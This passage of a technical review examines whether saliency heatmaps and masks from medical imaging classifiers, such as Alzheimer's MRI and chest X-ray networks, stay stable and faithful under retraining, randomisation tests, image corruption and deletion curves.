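Here $X'_m$ is the masked map and $f$ is the network's score for Alzheimer's disease. The new exponent $\beta_1$ controls how the penalty for altering a voxel grows with the size of the change. The researchers chose $\beta_1 = 0.1$, at which altering a voxel by 1% adds a penalty of $0.01^{0.1} = 0.63$, almost two thirds of the penalty for replacing it completely. The search therefore avoids faint changes and replaces a few voxels completely. At $\beta_1 = 2$, the penalty for the same 1% change is only 0.0001,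 and the mask spread over nearly the whole brain. The researchers chose all four constants partly by looking at the resulting masks.

The researchers computed two kinds of mask. A group mask has to work for all the patients whom the network classified correctly, which is possible because the brains are aligned. A session mask is fitted to one scan, so the search could fit accidental details in that image. To prevent this, the researchers multiplied $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ by 100 for these masks. Group masks were sensitive to bad data, and the researchers had to remove one scan in which the software had labelled the eyes as grey matter.

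### Two measures of agreement

To compare masks, Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues used an atlas that divides the brain into 120 regions. For each region $r$, they added up how much the mask deletes, $a_r = \sum_{u \in r}(1-m(u))$. The similarity of two masks with regional totals $a$ and $b$ is the cosine of the angle between the two lists:

$$\text{similarity}(a,b) = \frac{\sum_r a_r b_r}{\sqrt{\sum_r a_r^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_r b_r^2}}$$

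Suppose the atlas had only three regions: the hippocampus, the amygdala and the thalamus. Mask A has totals of (3, 4, 0) and mask B has (4, 3, 0), so their similarity is (12 + 12)/(5 × 5) = 0.96. Mask C, with totals of (0, 3, 4), has a similarity of 12/25 = 0.48 with A. A mask with totals of (6, 8, 0) has a similarity of 1 with A even though it deletes twice as much. The measure also ignores position within a region, so two masks at opposite ends of the hippocampus count as identical.

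For the other measure, the researchers applied a mask made for one network to the patients' images, gave the altered images to a second network, and recorded the average probability that the second network gave to the correct diagnosis. A value near 0 means that the mask misleads both networks, while a value near 1 means that the second network still recognises the disease, so high values indicate disagreement. The same calculation works for masks made for different scans.

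| What differs between the two masks | Regional similarity | Probability of the correct diagnosis under the other mask |
|---|---|---|
| Scan of the same patient, same network | 0.94 | 0.11 |
| Patient, same network | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| Cohort (ADNI or AIBL), same network | 0.89 to 0.99 | below 0.001 |
| Random start and fold | 0.65 | 0.78 |
| Random start only | 0.69 | 0.82 |

The masks for the five folds looked medically sensible. In every fold, the five most heavily masked regions included a hippocampus and a parahippocampal gyrus, which are among the areas that Alzheimer's disease damages most. The fusiform gyrus was among the five in four folds, the amygdala in three, and the putamen, pallidum, thalamus and inferior temporal gyrus in one each. A neurologist who saw only one of these masks would probably have approved of it, and could not have known that another training run would produce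 a different one.

Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues concluded that the regions a network identifies depend mainly on its random initialization and training process, and that deep learning may not yet be able to find stable regions of interest in this field.

### How far the masks support that conclusion

The evidence that retraining altered the masks more than switching patients did is weak, because it comes from comparing group masks with session masks, which used values of $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ that differed by a factor of 100. For the same network and patients, changing just one of these constants by that factor reduced the masks' similarity to between 0.82 and 0.91. Changing $\beta_2$ from 1 to 3 reduced it to 0.70, about as low as retraining did.

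Their comparison between cohorts is a better baseline because it uses only group masks. With the network fixed, masks made from American and Australian patients had an average similarity of 0.94, even though the search ran for longer on the Australian data. Retraining the network from a new random start reduced the similarity to 0.69. The evidence for instability is therefore stronger than the researchers' comparison with patients suggests, although it comes from one network design, and the reruns used five networks trained on a single fold.

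The claim that the training data matter less than the random start is harder to support. Any two folds share three of the four parts they train on, so the experiment changed only a quarter of the training patients. A study that changed all of them might find a larger effect.

The smallest mask may not be unique. For example, a network might add 2 points for tissue loss in each of three regions, subtract 3 from the sum, and diagnose Alzheimer's disease if the result is positive. A patient with damage in all three regions scores 3. Restoring any two regions lowers the score to −1, so there are three equally small masks. Any two of these masks share one region, so their cosine similarity is 0.5 even though the network is the same. In principle, a small difference between two retrained networks could make the search find a different one of these masks.

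The cross-network test largely answers this objection. If retraining had reproduced the same network, any mask that misled the original would also have misled the copy, no matter which of the equivalent masks the search had found. Instead, the retrained networks still gave the correct diagnosis an average probability of 0.82, so the networks must respond differently to the same altered brain.

However, this doesn't prove that the networks rely on different regions. Suppose a second network adds the same 2 points per region but subtracts only 1 from the total. The patient scores 5, and restoring two regions lowers the score to 1, which still gives a diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease. The mask fails to transfer even though both networks use the same three regions with the same weights. An average of 0.82 could also result from some pairs of networks agreeing completely and others not agreeing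 at all.

The fill value is another problem, because a solid patch with a grey-matter probability of 1 is unlike anything in the training data. In a real brain, grey matter lies in thin folds and small clusters between white matter and fluid. A network may change its answer because the patch is strange, and networks that use the same regions of ordinary scans could react to it differently. *Explainable Deep CNNs for MRI-Based Diagnosis of Alzheimer's Disease* (2020) makes a similar objection to covering patches of a brain scan and instead proposes swapping patches between the patient's scan and a reference scan. Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues acknowledged that their fill makes sense only for quantitative maps, and suggested that a generated healthy version of the patient's own brain could be used for ordinary MRI scans.

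They also inferred from the masks' small size that the networks ignore most of the brain. That doesn't follow, because other regions may still contribute to the score, as the third region does in the example above.

The study's title describes it as an assessment of robustness, but the researchers measured stability under retraining. They did not blur the scans, add noise or degrade them in any other way. The only test of prediction robustness was the Australian data, and the networks passed it. Unstable masks are a problem only if networks with different masks eventually behave differently.

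### Why equally good networks can differ

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) gave evidence in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* that retrained networks can behave differently. Underspecification is dangerous when networks that are equally accurate on held-out data from the training source behave differently on other data, because developers cannot use the usual accuracy test to choose between them.

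For example, suppose patients in the training and test data always lose the same percentage of tissue from the hippocampus and the amygdala. A network could use the hippocampus, the amygdala or the average of the two, and its predictions would be identical, so the test set could not reveal which it uses. If a hospital then installs a scanner that makes a 20% loss in the amygdala look like 10%, the three possible networks give scores of 20, 10 and 15 for a patient who has lost 20% of both regions. If the threshold for a diagnosis is 12, the network that uses the amygdala misses the patient.

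D'Amour and colleagues distinguish this problem from cases where a shortcut fits the training data best. If surgical ink predicts melanoma better than the lesion alone does, every well-trained network is likely to use the ink, so they should all fail in similar ways. In an underspecified task, several solutions fit the data about equally well, so the random start can determine which shortcut a network learns, or whether it learns one.

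Their medical experiments used ten networks for diabetic eye disease that differed only in the random start of fine-tuning. AUROC varied more between networks on images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test set. The unseen camera supplied only 287 images, against 3,712 in the standard set, but the extra variation was still statistically significant after accounting for this difference (p = 0.007). For two of the networks, the match between predicted risk and actual disease was almost the same on each of the four familiar cameras, but differed clearly between the two networks on the new one.

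A similar experiment with ten skin-disease networks gave weaker results. Accuracy varied more between networks for some skin types than it did overall. The variation was larger than chance would easily explain for skin type IV on a six-point scale from light to dark (p = 0.03), but not for type II (p = 0.29). D'Amour and colleagues described these results as exploratory.

They also retrained a network for everyday photographs 50 times. Accuracy on clean images averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. When they heavily pixelated the images, average accuracy fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. The Alzheimer's study did not include this kind of test. The results suggest that networks with equal accuracy and different masks could also differ in how well they tolerate degraded scans, but confirming this would require measuring both on the same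 networks.

The Alzheimer's results contain one hint of such a difference. The network from the first fold had the second-highest balanced accuracy on ADNI (0.89) but the lowest on AIBL (0.85, compared with 0.91 or 0.92 for the others). This may be partly due to chance, because AIBL, the Australian dataset, has only 76 patients.

### Ten trainings and four heatmap methods

In *Testing the robustness of attribution methods for convolutional neural networks*, Eitel and Ritter (2019) had also retrained an Alzheimer's classifier, but to compare heatmap methods. They used 969 ADNI scans from 344 people and trained the same network ten times from different random starts. Balanced accuracy averaged 86.7% and varied from 83.1% to 90.1%. This is a wide range for identical training settings, though the test set had only 30 patients and 30 controls.

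They then made heatmaps with four methods. Gradient × input multiplies the slope at each voxel by the voxel's value. Guided backpropagation sends the slopes back through the network but discards negative ones. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides the class score among the inputs of each layer in turn, from the output back to the voxels. The fourth method was occlusion. Even when averaged over all correctly classified patients, some guided backpropagation heatmaps highlighted the hippocampus and others did not. Several gave a lot of weight to the cerebellum.

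For each network, Eitel and Ritter listed the top ten brain regions by total heatmap value, by heatmap value relative to the region's size, and by the ratio of the total in patients to the total in controls. The table gives the average percentage of regions that two networks' lists had in common.

| Heatmap method | Total | Relative to size | Patients relative to controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 72.6% | 69.0% | 46.4% |
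| Guided backpropagation | 96.6% | 80.6% | 68.6% |
| LRP | 96.8% | 88.4% | 78.0% |
| Occlusion | 84.6% | 74.2% | 67.8% |

The same ten networks can thus appear to agree on almost every region or on fewer than half. Agreement on total heat is high partly because large regions, such as the cerebral white matter and the cerebellum, collect the most heat due to their size and so appear on nearly every list. The ratio of heat in patients to heat in controls is closer to what a doctor would want to know, and agreement on it was the lowest for every method.

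Eitel and Ritter concluded that LRP and guided backpropagation were the most robust methods. They recognised that the heatmaps probably varied because training runs had reached different solutions, but still preferred methods that gave similar heatmaps. Singh, Sengupta and Lakshminarayanan (2020), in *Explainable deep learning models in medical image analysis*, also treated the experiment as evidence of which heatmap method is better.

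Thibeau-Sutre, Collin and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability of Machine Learning Methods Applied to Neuroimaging*, argued that a method that always produces the same heatmap may fail to show real differences between networks. Guided backpropagation is one such method, since other researchers had found that its heatmaps hardly change when random numbers replace a network's weights. The review therefore recommends testing the heatmap method and the network separately.

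The mask study first checked, with the network fixed, that masks stayed similar across repeat scans and cohorts. A method that ignored the weights would have passed those checks too, but its masks would also have stayed similar after retraining. Similarity fell to 0.69 after retraining, so the masks must depend on the weights. The mask study is therefore better evidence of unstable networks than Eitel and Ritter's experiment, which had no baseline with the network fixed.

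In the same review, Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues suggested starting with plain gradients or Grad-CAM for brain images, then comparing several methods. They did not recommend starting with their own method, and listed its drawbacks as the number of constants to set and the risk that the mask creates artefacts. They also warned against using the pictures these methods produce to make medical discoveries. A disease may affect the frontal lobe even if a classifier does not use that region, because the classifier may be able to detect the disease without it.

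### Four numbers against a three-dimensional network

One way to avoid unstable regions is to choose the regions in advance. In *Feature robustness and sex differences in medical imaging*, Petersen, Feragen and colleagues (2022) compared a convolutional network with a logistic regression, a formula that weights and adds its inputs and converts the sum to a probability. The regression's four inputs were the patient's age, the volume inside the skull, and the volumes of the hippocampus and the neighbouring entorhinal cortex. The network had 337,000 weights and received the whole ADNI scan.

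To see how much the training data mattered, the researchers drew five balanced test sets of 100 people. For each test set, they built five sets of 379 people for training and validation, with the proportion of women rising from 0% to 100% in equal steps. They divided these sets in different ways to train 125 logistic regressions and 50 networks. They tested all of these models on Alzheimer's patients and healthy controls. They also used the models to predict whether people with mild cognitive impairment would develop Alzheimer's disease within five years, a task the models had not been trained for.

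The logistic regression was significantly more accurate than the network, and its performance did not depend on the proportion of women in the training data. The network generally did better for both sexes when its training data included more women. All three statistically significant effects were in people with mild cognitive impairment, so the evidence that sex composition affects ordinary Alzheimer's detection is weak. Petersen and colleagues suggested that women may be diagnosed at an earlier stage of brain damage, which would make their scans more useful for training, but they did not test this.

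A logistic regression of this kind has a single best set of weights for a given training set, so retraining it from a new random start should produce nearly the same weights. It also needs no heatmap, because anyone can read its four weights. However, it cannot use signs of disease outside the regions its designers chose, and it depends on other software to measure those regions correctly. Petersen and colleagues noted that the network might perform as well as the regression if it had more training data.

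Other results also suggest that three-dimensional networks had little advantage over simpler classifiers on this task. In *Reproducible evaluation of classification methods in Alzheimer's disease* (2018), a linear classifier trained on ADNI voxel values had a balanced accuracy of 0.85 on scans from 1.5-tesla scanners and 0.88 on scans from 3-tesla scanners. The five networks in the mask study averaged 0.88. The studies used different patients and test sets, so the comparison is indirect, but it casts doubt on whether the networks' extra flexibility justified their instability.

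### Later Alzheimer's classifiers

Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues had hoped that more data, better starting weights or a different training strategy would make the regions more stable. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) changed the training strategy in *Quantitative Evaluation of the Saliency Map for Alzheimer's Disease Classifier*. They added adversarial versions of the scans to the training data and hid parts of each scan, often those with the largest gradients, which pushed the network to use more of the brain. To judge the heatmaps, they divided the brain into 95 regions and correlated each region's heatmap value with the tissue the patient lost there over time. The average correlation rose from 0.32 with ordinary training to 0.60 with both changes.

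Performance on outside data also improved. On AIBL, accuracy rose only from 88.6% to 90.3%, but balanced accuracy rose from 62% to 87%. The ordinary network had missed most of the Australian patients. Sensitivity rose from 27.5% to 81.4%, while specificity fell from 97.2% to 92.9%.

The new training could have improved the heatmaps and the performance separately, so the better heatmaps may not explain the better performance. The correlation with tissue loss measures plausibility rather than faithfulness. Zhang and colleagues give one figure for each training strategy and do not report how much it varies between reruns, so some of the improvement could be the kind of variation that Eitel and Ritter saw between identical training runs.

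Better starting weights may make networks more stable when retrained. *AdaptAD* (2026) adapts a large pretrained network to Alzheimer's diagnosis by adjusting a small number of added weights. Its heatmaps were nearly the same as those of a network in which all the weights could change. Both concentrated on the fluid-filled ventricles, the white matter around them and the inferior temporal region. MedicalNet, a different pretrained network, concentrated on the hippocampus. This pattern would make sense if the pretrained weights largely determine which regions a network uses. However, the researchers averaged the heatmaps over three random starts before comparing them, which removes the variation that a test of retraining stability needs to measure.

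A network's masks could stay exactly the same each time it is retrained even if the network does not use signs of the disease. Researchers often remove the skull from brain scans before training, as Petersen and colleagues did. *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification* (2025) reports that this step gives networks a shortcut. The study used 990 scans of patients and 990 of controls, matched for age and sex and taken with a consistent protocol, so careful selection of patients does not remove the problem. Networks retrained on the same processed scans all have access to the same shortcut, which could make their masks agree closely.

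## Tests of the heatmaps themselves, 2018–2026

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) gave guided backpropagation its poor reputation. The paper introduced a test that replaces a network's weights with random numbers, erasing everything the network has learned. If the heatmap for an image stays the same, it cannot show what the network had learned, including any shortcut. Researchers have since tested whether heatmaps match radiologists' outlines, agree between retrained networks, stay the same when the image changes slightly, and mark regions whose removal changes the prediction. Most methods pass some of these tests and fail others, partly because the tests measure different properties.

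### Random weights and random labels

Adebayo and colleagues randomised the weights of a trained network in stages, starting at the output and working back towards the image. After each stage, they recomputed the heatmap for the same image and compared it with the original heatmap. They tested Inception v3, a large network trained on everyday photographs, and smaller networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

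Randomizing the network's weights changed plain gradient and Grad-CAM heatmaps but not guided backpropagation heatmaps, even when every weight was random. Heatmaps from Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM heatmap by a guided backpropagation heatmap, also did not change.

Integrated gradients and gradient × input were harder to judge. In the heatmap of a bird photograph, the bird remained visible after several stages of randomization. The ranking of pixels stayed similar to the original when the researchers used the absolute heatmap values, but when they kept the plus and minus signs, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as they randomized the layers nearest the output.

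Suppose four pixels have brightness 0, 0, 9 and 1, and the slopes of the class score at those pixels are 2, −1, 1 and −2. Gradient × input multiplies each brightness by its slope, which gives 0, 0, 9 and −2. Random slopes of −1, 3, −2 and 1 give 0, 0, −18 and 1. The third pixel stands out both times because it is the brightest, although with the random slopes it counts as evidence against the class. A heatmap of absolute values hides this change of sign. A metal marker is white on an X-ray, so it would tend to stand out in such a heatmap whether or not the network relied on it.

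Some heatmaps also resemble the output of an edge detector, a tool that marks sharp transitions in an image without using a trained network. Adebayo and colleagues explained this with a network that has one 3 × 3 filter, sets negative filter responses to zero, and adds up the rest. The slope at a pixel depends only on which of the nearby responses are positive. That pattern is the same throughout an even area, so the slopes are equal, but it changes at an edge, which makes the edge visible in the heatmap. This happens even if the filter is random. Since a lesion often has a visible border, such a heatmap could trace the lesion even if the network had learned nothing about it.

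In a second test, the researchers shuffled the training labels and trained networks until they had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. These networks did no better than chance on new images. Gradient and Grad-CAM heatmaps again differed from those of properly trained networks, but guided backpropagation still gave positive values to most of the digit in an image of a zero. If a heatmap of a CT scan looks the same when the network has been trained on randomly assigned diagnoses, it cannot explain how the network connects a scan with its diagnosis.

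### Verdicts that depend on the images

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reported that these verdicts were less general than they first appeared, because the result of the randomisation test depends on the kind of images used. If a photograph contains one object on a plain background, even a sound method might highlight that object for both a trained and a random network. To avoid this problem, the researchers made images containing both a digit and a shape, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. Guided backpropagation and plain gradients both highlighted the object that determined the label, and both gave visibly different heatmaps for a random network, so the experiment gave no reason to prefer either method.

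*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) supports a narrower criticism. Every method it tested that leaves gradients unmodified during backpropagation responded to random weights. Guided backpropagation modifies gradients by discarding negative values.

Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, applied the test to chest X-rays. They compared eight heatmap methods, using 10,675 images from a pneumothorax collection and 14,863 from a pneumonia collection. They measured how similar two heatmaps were with the structural similarity index, which compares local brightness, contrast and pattern. The index is 1 for identical pictures and close to 0 for pictures with no structure in common.

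They also counted a heatmap as changed enough only if, once every weight was random, it resembled the original less than the heatmaps of two different X-rays resemble each other. They estimated the similarity between different X-rays' heatmaps from 50 random pairs for each method. The table compares their results with those of Adebayo and colleagues. XRAI builds on integrated gradients and marks whole regions instead of single pixels.

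| Heatmap method | Everyday images | Pneumothorax X-rays | Pneumonia X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Grad-CAM | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Guided backpropagation | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Integrated gradients | Mixed | Fail | Fail |
| XRAI | Not tested | Fail | Fail |

The pass mark may explain part of the disagreement over guided backpropagation. Chest X-rays show much the same anatomy, so the method's heatmaps for different patients may look alike, which would make the mark easy to reach. In *Gradient-Based Saliency Maps Are Not Trustworthy Visual Explanations* (Venkatesh, Mutasa and colleagues, 2024), integrated gradients and XRAI failed on both chest collections but passed on bone and joint X-rays. Grad-CAM also passed on the bone and joint X-rays, and is the only method that passed in all of these experiments.

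A pass means only that the heatmap depends on the network's weights. A method that marked a different random region for every set of weights would also pass.

### Radiologists' outlines

Many clinical papers use heatmaps to show where a disease is, so Arun and colleagues also compared heatmaps with outlines drawn by experts. They used each pixel's heatmap value as a score for whether the pixel lies inside the outline. At any threshold, precision is the share of pixels above the threshold that lie inside the outline, and recall is the share of pixels inside the outline that are above the threshold. The area under the precision-recall curve is 1 for a perfect match.

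The study added two comparisons: a network trained on the outlines, and the average of all the outlines in the training and validation data, a single picture that is the same for every patient.

| What marks the disease | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Worst heatmap method (smoothed integrated gradients) | 0.024 | 0.160 |
| Average outline, identical for every patient | 0.142 | 0.465 |
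| Best heatmap method (XRAI) | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Network trained on outlines | 0.404 | 0.596 |

XRAI was the only method that did significantly better than the average outline, but it had failed the randomisation test on the same X-rays. Agreement with radiologists therefore does not reliably show that a heatmap depends on the network. SmoothGrad averages gradient heatmaps over copies of the image with random noise added. Its pneumonia heatmaps matched the outlines better when the network's weights were random than when they were trained.

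*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021) measured how well seven heatmap methods and a group of radiologists located ten findings on X-rays from CheXpert, a large public collection. Two other radiologists drew the reference outlines independently of that group. The researchers tested each combination of heatmap method and network design with an ensemble of 30 trained networks.

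The researchers compared Grad-CAM on DenseNet121, which generally did best, with the second group of radiologists. Its overlap with the reference outlines was on average 26.6% lower than theirs. It was 29.4% worse on a more lenient measure, which required only that the brightest pixel fall inside the outline. The gap was widest for findings that were small, had complex shapes or appeared several times in one image. Grad-CAM's overlap was 76.2% lower than the radiologists' for lung lesions, but 56.1% higher for consolidation, where fluid or other material fills part of the lung.

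Some of this follows from Grad-CAM's coarse grid, which produces smooth blobs that fit a large cloudy area better than a thin tube. For example, the ensemble detected support devices, such as tubes, with an AUROC of 0.969, but the heatmap's brightest pixel fell on the device in only 35.7% of cases. The coarse grid probably isn't the only reason, since a large blob can still have its peak in the right place.

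Saporta and colleagues acknowledged that a poor match between heatmap and outline could come from either the network or the heatmap method. Arun and colleagues noted that much of a chest tube may lie outside the outline of a pneumothorax. If a network relies on the tube, a faithful heatmap would then score badly. Comparing heatmaps with outlines can establish whether a heatmap can be used to locate disease, but not whether the network detects the disease or a shortcut.

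Heatmaps can match lesions less closely in three-dimensional images. In *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images*, a radiologist rated 150 Grad-CAM heatmaps from a three-dimensional convolutional network without knowing which method had produced them. Only 37 highlighted a slice that contained the lesion, and none accurately marked its core.

### Agreement between retrained networks

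Arun and colleagues tested what they called repeatability by training a second InceptionV3 network from another random start and comparing its heatmaps with those of the first. XRAI again scored highest, with an average similarity of 0.643 for pneumothorax and 0.836 for pneumonia. SmoothGrad scored lowest, at 0.176 and 0.270. The outputs of two networks trained to outline pneumothorax were far more similar, at 0.976.

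They treated repeatability as a desirable trait of a heatmap method, though they noted that two networks need not have the same explanation. This criterion conflicts with the randomisation test, because a method that ignored the weights completely would be perfectly repeatable but fail that test. XRAI was highly repeatable and failed its randomisation tests, as one would expect of a method that depends only weakly on the weights. The outlining networks are also an unfair standard, because they were trained to produce the same outlines. A classifier's training doesn't specify which region to use, so low repeatability may correctly reflect real differences between networks, as with the retrained Alzheimer's classifiers of Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues.

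### How a heatmap can change while the prediction does not

Even with one network and nearly identical images, the heatmap and the prediction can behave differently. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, explained this with a very simple model. It multiplies the pixel values $x$ by weights $w$, adds them up, and passes the sum through a smooth function $H$:

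$$f(x) = H(w\cdot x), \qquad \nabla f(x) = H'(w\cdot x)\,w$$

The gradient heatmap is the second expression. If the image changes from $x$ to $x'$, the change in the heatmap has an upper limit:

$$\lVert \nabla f(x') - \nabla f(x)\rVert \;\le\; \max|H''|\;\lVert w\rVert^2\;\lVert x'-x\rVert$$

The curvature $H''$ is how fast the slope changes. When it is large, a tiny change in the image can produce a very different heatmap.

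For example, suppose an image has one pixel, the weight is 1, and $H(s) = s + 0.01\sin(100s)$, which is a straight line with a fine ripple. At a brightness of 0, the slope is 2. At a brightness of 0.0314, the slope is 0, so the pixel disappears from the heatmap, although the score has risen by only 0.0314. If the threshold for a diagnosis is 0.5, the diagnosis doesn't change.

The diagnosis can also change while the heatmap stays the same. In a purely linear model, the score is $w\cdot x$ and the gradient is $w$ for every image, so changing the image enough to reverse the diagnosis would not alter a heatmap of the gradient.

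The sensitivity of the prediction depends on the slope. For a network with two classes, *Input-Dependent Fisher Information for Local Sensitivity Analysis of Medical Image Classifiers* (Sengupta and Anastasio, 2026) gives the approximate change in the predicted probabilities when the image changes by a small amount $\delta$, measured as a divergence between the old and new probabilities:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,p_1p_2\,(\nabla s\cdot\delta)^2$$

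Here $s$ is the difference between the two class scores, and $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the class probabilities. The product $p_1p_2$ is 0.25 when both probabilities are 0.5, but about 0.01 when they are 0.99 and 0.01, so a confident prediction changes little even where the slope of $s$ is steep.

The stability of a gradient heatmap depends on curvature, while the robustness of the prediction depends on slope and confidence. A heatmap's stability therefore does not show whether the prediction will survive a change of scanner. Grad-CAM also uses a later layer's feature maps, so this algebra does not describe it exactly, but experiments have found the same separation between heatmap stability and prediction robustness.

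Bhusal and colleagues found that adding adversarial images to the training data made heatmaps more stable under random noise. On pictures of clothing, however, the heatmaps changed more relative to the change in the network's scores (a ratio of 13.12, against 11.03 with ordinary training), and accuracy fell from 89.9% to 79.9%. Smoothing the network's internal feature maps reduced the ratio from 13.12 to 11.77. Sixty-five volunteers rated the heatmaps from smoothed networks as more trustworthy, which is a judgement of plausibility.

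### Slightly altered medical images

Zhang and colleagues lowered the AUROC of a commercial chest X-ray prototype without changing its heatmaps. They then proposed measuring the correlation between changes in the prediction and changes in the heatmap, which would have to be high for a heatmap to serve as a warning. The correlation was low for popular heatmap methods on two collections of altered chest X-rays. Experts who tried to pick out the altered images were right less than 44.8% of the time, so a clinician would be unlikely to notice the alterations.

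The broadest comparison is by Repetto, Maljkovic and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Robustness of Explainable AI in Medical Image Recognition*. They tested ten heatmap methods on eight networks, four convolutional and four transformers, with photographs of skin lesions, retinal scans and children's chest X-rays. In one part of the study, they searched for an altered image $x'$ that made the heatmap as different as possible while leaving the diagnosis alone. The search minimises

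$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i\in P} I_i(x') + \lambda L(x')$$

where $P$ is the set of the $k$ brightest pixels in the original heatmap, $I_i(x')$ is the new heatmap value at pixel $i$, and $L$ is a penalty for moving away from the original prediction. No pixel could change by more than 2/255 of the full brightness range, which is too little to see.

In the other part, they lowered the contrast of the images, compressed them as JPEG files or added speckle noise. Each row of the table below gives accuracy on the skin images and the average structural similarity between heatmaps before and after the change. ConvNeXt is a recent convolutional network, and Grad-CAM++ is a refinement of Grad-CAM.

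| Network and corruption | Accuracy | Grad-CAM++ similarity | SmoothGrad similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, lower contrast | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.62 |
| ResNet-50, JPEG compression | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.61 |
| ResNet-50, speckle noise | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.61 |
| ConvNeXt, lower contrast | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| ConvNeXt, JPEG compression | 0.83 | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| ConvNeXt, speckle noise | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.81 |

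On the original images, ResNet-50 had an accuracy of 0.91 and ConvNeXt 0.93. For ResNet-50, the Grad-CAM++ heatmaps changed little when accuracy held and more when it fell, as they should. For ConvNeXt, lower contrast did not affect accuracy and JPEG compression reduced it by ten percentage points, but Grad-CAM++ similarity was 0.58 in both cases. SmoothGrad similarity hardly varied. Repetto and colleagues considered SmoothGrad the most robust method for convolutional networks overall, but on these figures it would not reveal the lost accuracy. These figures are averages, so similarity could still be informative for individual patients.

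SmoothGrad's figures may be steady because the method adds random noise, which can make its heatmaps differ between two runs on the same unaltered image. Comparing two such runs would show how much of the difference is unrelated to the corruption.

The results also depend on the similarity measure. Structural similarity falls when a bright spot moves by one pixel, so Repetto and colleagues introduced a measure that is less sensitive to small shifts. It replaces each pixel with the average of its 3 × 3 neighbourhood, scales each heatmap to add up to 1, and subtracts from 1 a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. For example, suppose two heatmaps each have one bright pixel, and these pixels are side by side. Averaging spreads each one over nine pixels, six of which overlap, so the agreement is 6/9, or 0.67, instead of 0. For chest X-rays under attack, plain gradients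 on ResNet-50 scored 0.76 on this measure and only 0.31 on structural similarity, because the fine detail had changed but the bright areas had stayed in roughly the same place.

Heatmaps can be unstable even without an attack. For *CAMEO*, Attia and Mukherjee (2026) trained a network to recognise melanoma and added imperceptible noise to 3,000 of its training images. On average, an image's Grad-CAM heatmaps with and without the noise had a structural similarity of 0.758, with values ranging from 0.451 to 0.967. For 24.8% of the images, the similarity fell below 0.7, the study's chosen threshold for an unstable heatmap.

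The researchers interpreted an unstable heatmap as a sign that the network was using a fragile shortcut instead of the lesion. They then used the heatmaps to separate lesions from the surrounding skin, repainted the skin in other tones, and retrained the network with more of these variants for images with unstable heatmaps. But their results show that a stable heatmap can also mark a shortcut. The related method Grad-CAM++ consistently highlighted a ruler in the upper right corner of the images, and the researchers had to erase that area from the heatmaps before using them. In 52.0% of the images, more than 40% of the combined heatmap values lay near the image border. Noise alone also cannot show whether a heatmap is unstable because the network uses a fragile shortcut or because its score has high curvature around a real lesion.

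### Deleting the bright patches

Deletion and insertion curves test faithfulness more directly. For a deletion curve, the tester removes the image patches with the highest heatmap values first and plots the network's confidence after each step. If the heatmap is faithful, confidence should fall quickly, which gives a small area under the curve. For an insertion curve, the tester starts with an empty image and restores the patches in the same order, so a faithful heatmap should give a large area.

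Suppose an image has four patches and the network's confidence is 0.9. Heatmap A ranks the lesion first, so confidence falls to 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 as the tester removes the patches in ranked order, and the area under the curve is 0.28. Heatmap B ranks the lesion last, so confidence falls to 0.85, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.1, and the area is 0.71. Now suppose the tester replaces patches with a colour so unusual that replacing any one of them cuts confidence to 0.2. Confidence then falls to 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 with A, and to 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1 with B. The areas are 0.23 and 0.28, so A, the better heatmap, loses nearly all its advantage.

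Poolpol and colleagues found this effect in breast MRI. They trained a vision transformer to sort 1,022 single-breast scans into no lesion, benign and malignant, and drew deletion curves for 116 test scans using four ways of removing a patch. Three filled the patch with black, white or the darkest value in the scan. The fourth, attention masking, excluded the patch from the transformer's attention calculations, so it needed no filler. The table gives the areas under the deletion curves, where lower is better. Gradient attention rollout combines the attention weights of all layers with gradients, and HiResCAM is a variant of Grad-CAM that does not average the gradients.

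| How patches disappear | Random order | Grad-CAM | Gradient attention rollout | HiResCAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.355 | 0.347 | 0.346 | 0.358 |
| White | 0.409 | 0.332 | 0.342 | 0.383 |
| Darkest value in the scan | 0.476 | 0.323 | 0.327 | 0.388 |
| Attention masking | 0.512 | 0.336 | 0.336 | 0.417 |

Every method looked about as good as removing patches at random when the patches were blacked out, but the same heatmaps were clearly better than random with attention masking. Poolpol and colleagues attributed this to the brightness of the black filler, which lay far outside the range of real scans. That can't be the whole explanation, because the white filler was just as far outside the range and still distinguished the methods from random removal. They also stressed that the ranking of the methods changed with the filler. The two best methods swapped places, but their confidence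 intervals overlap in every row, so the change in ranking is less certain than the finding that black patches erased the methods' advantage over random removal.

Grad-CAM and gradient attention rollout had nearly equal scores but produced noticeably different heatmaps for scans without a lesion. Deletion curves can therefore show that a heatmap is poor without showing which one is correct. The network's accuracy across the three classes was only moderate, at 0.57, and the ranking might differ for other networks.

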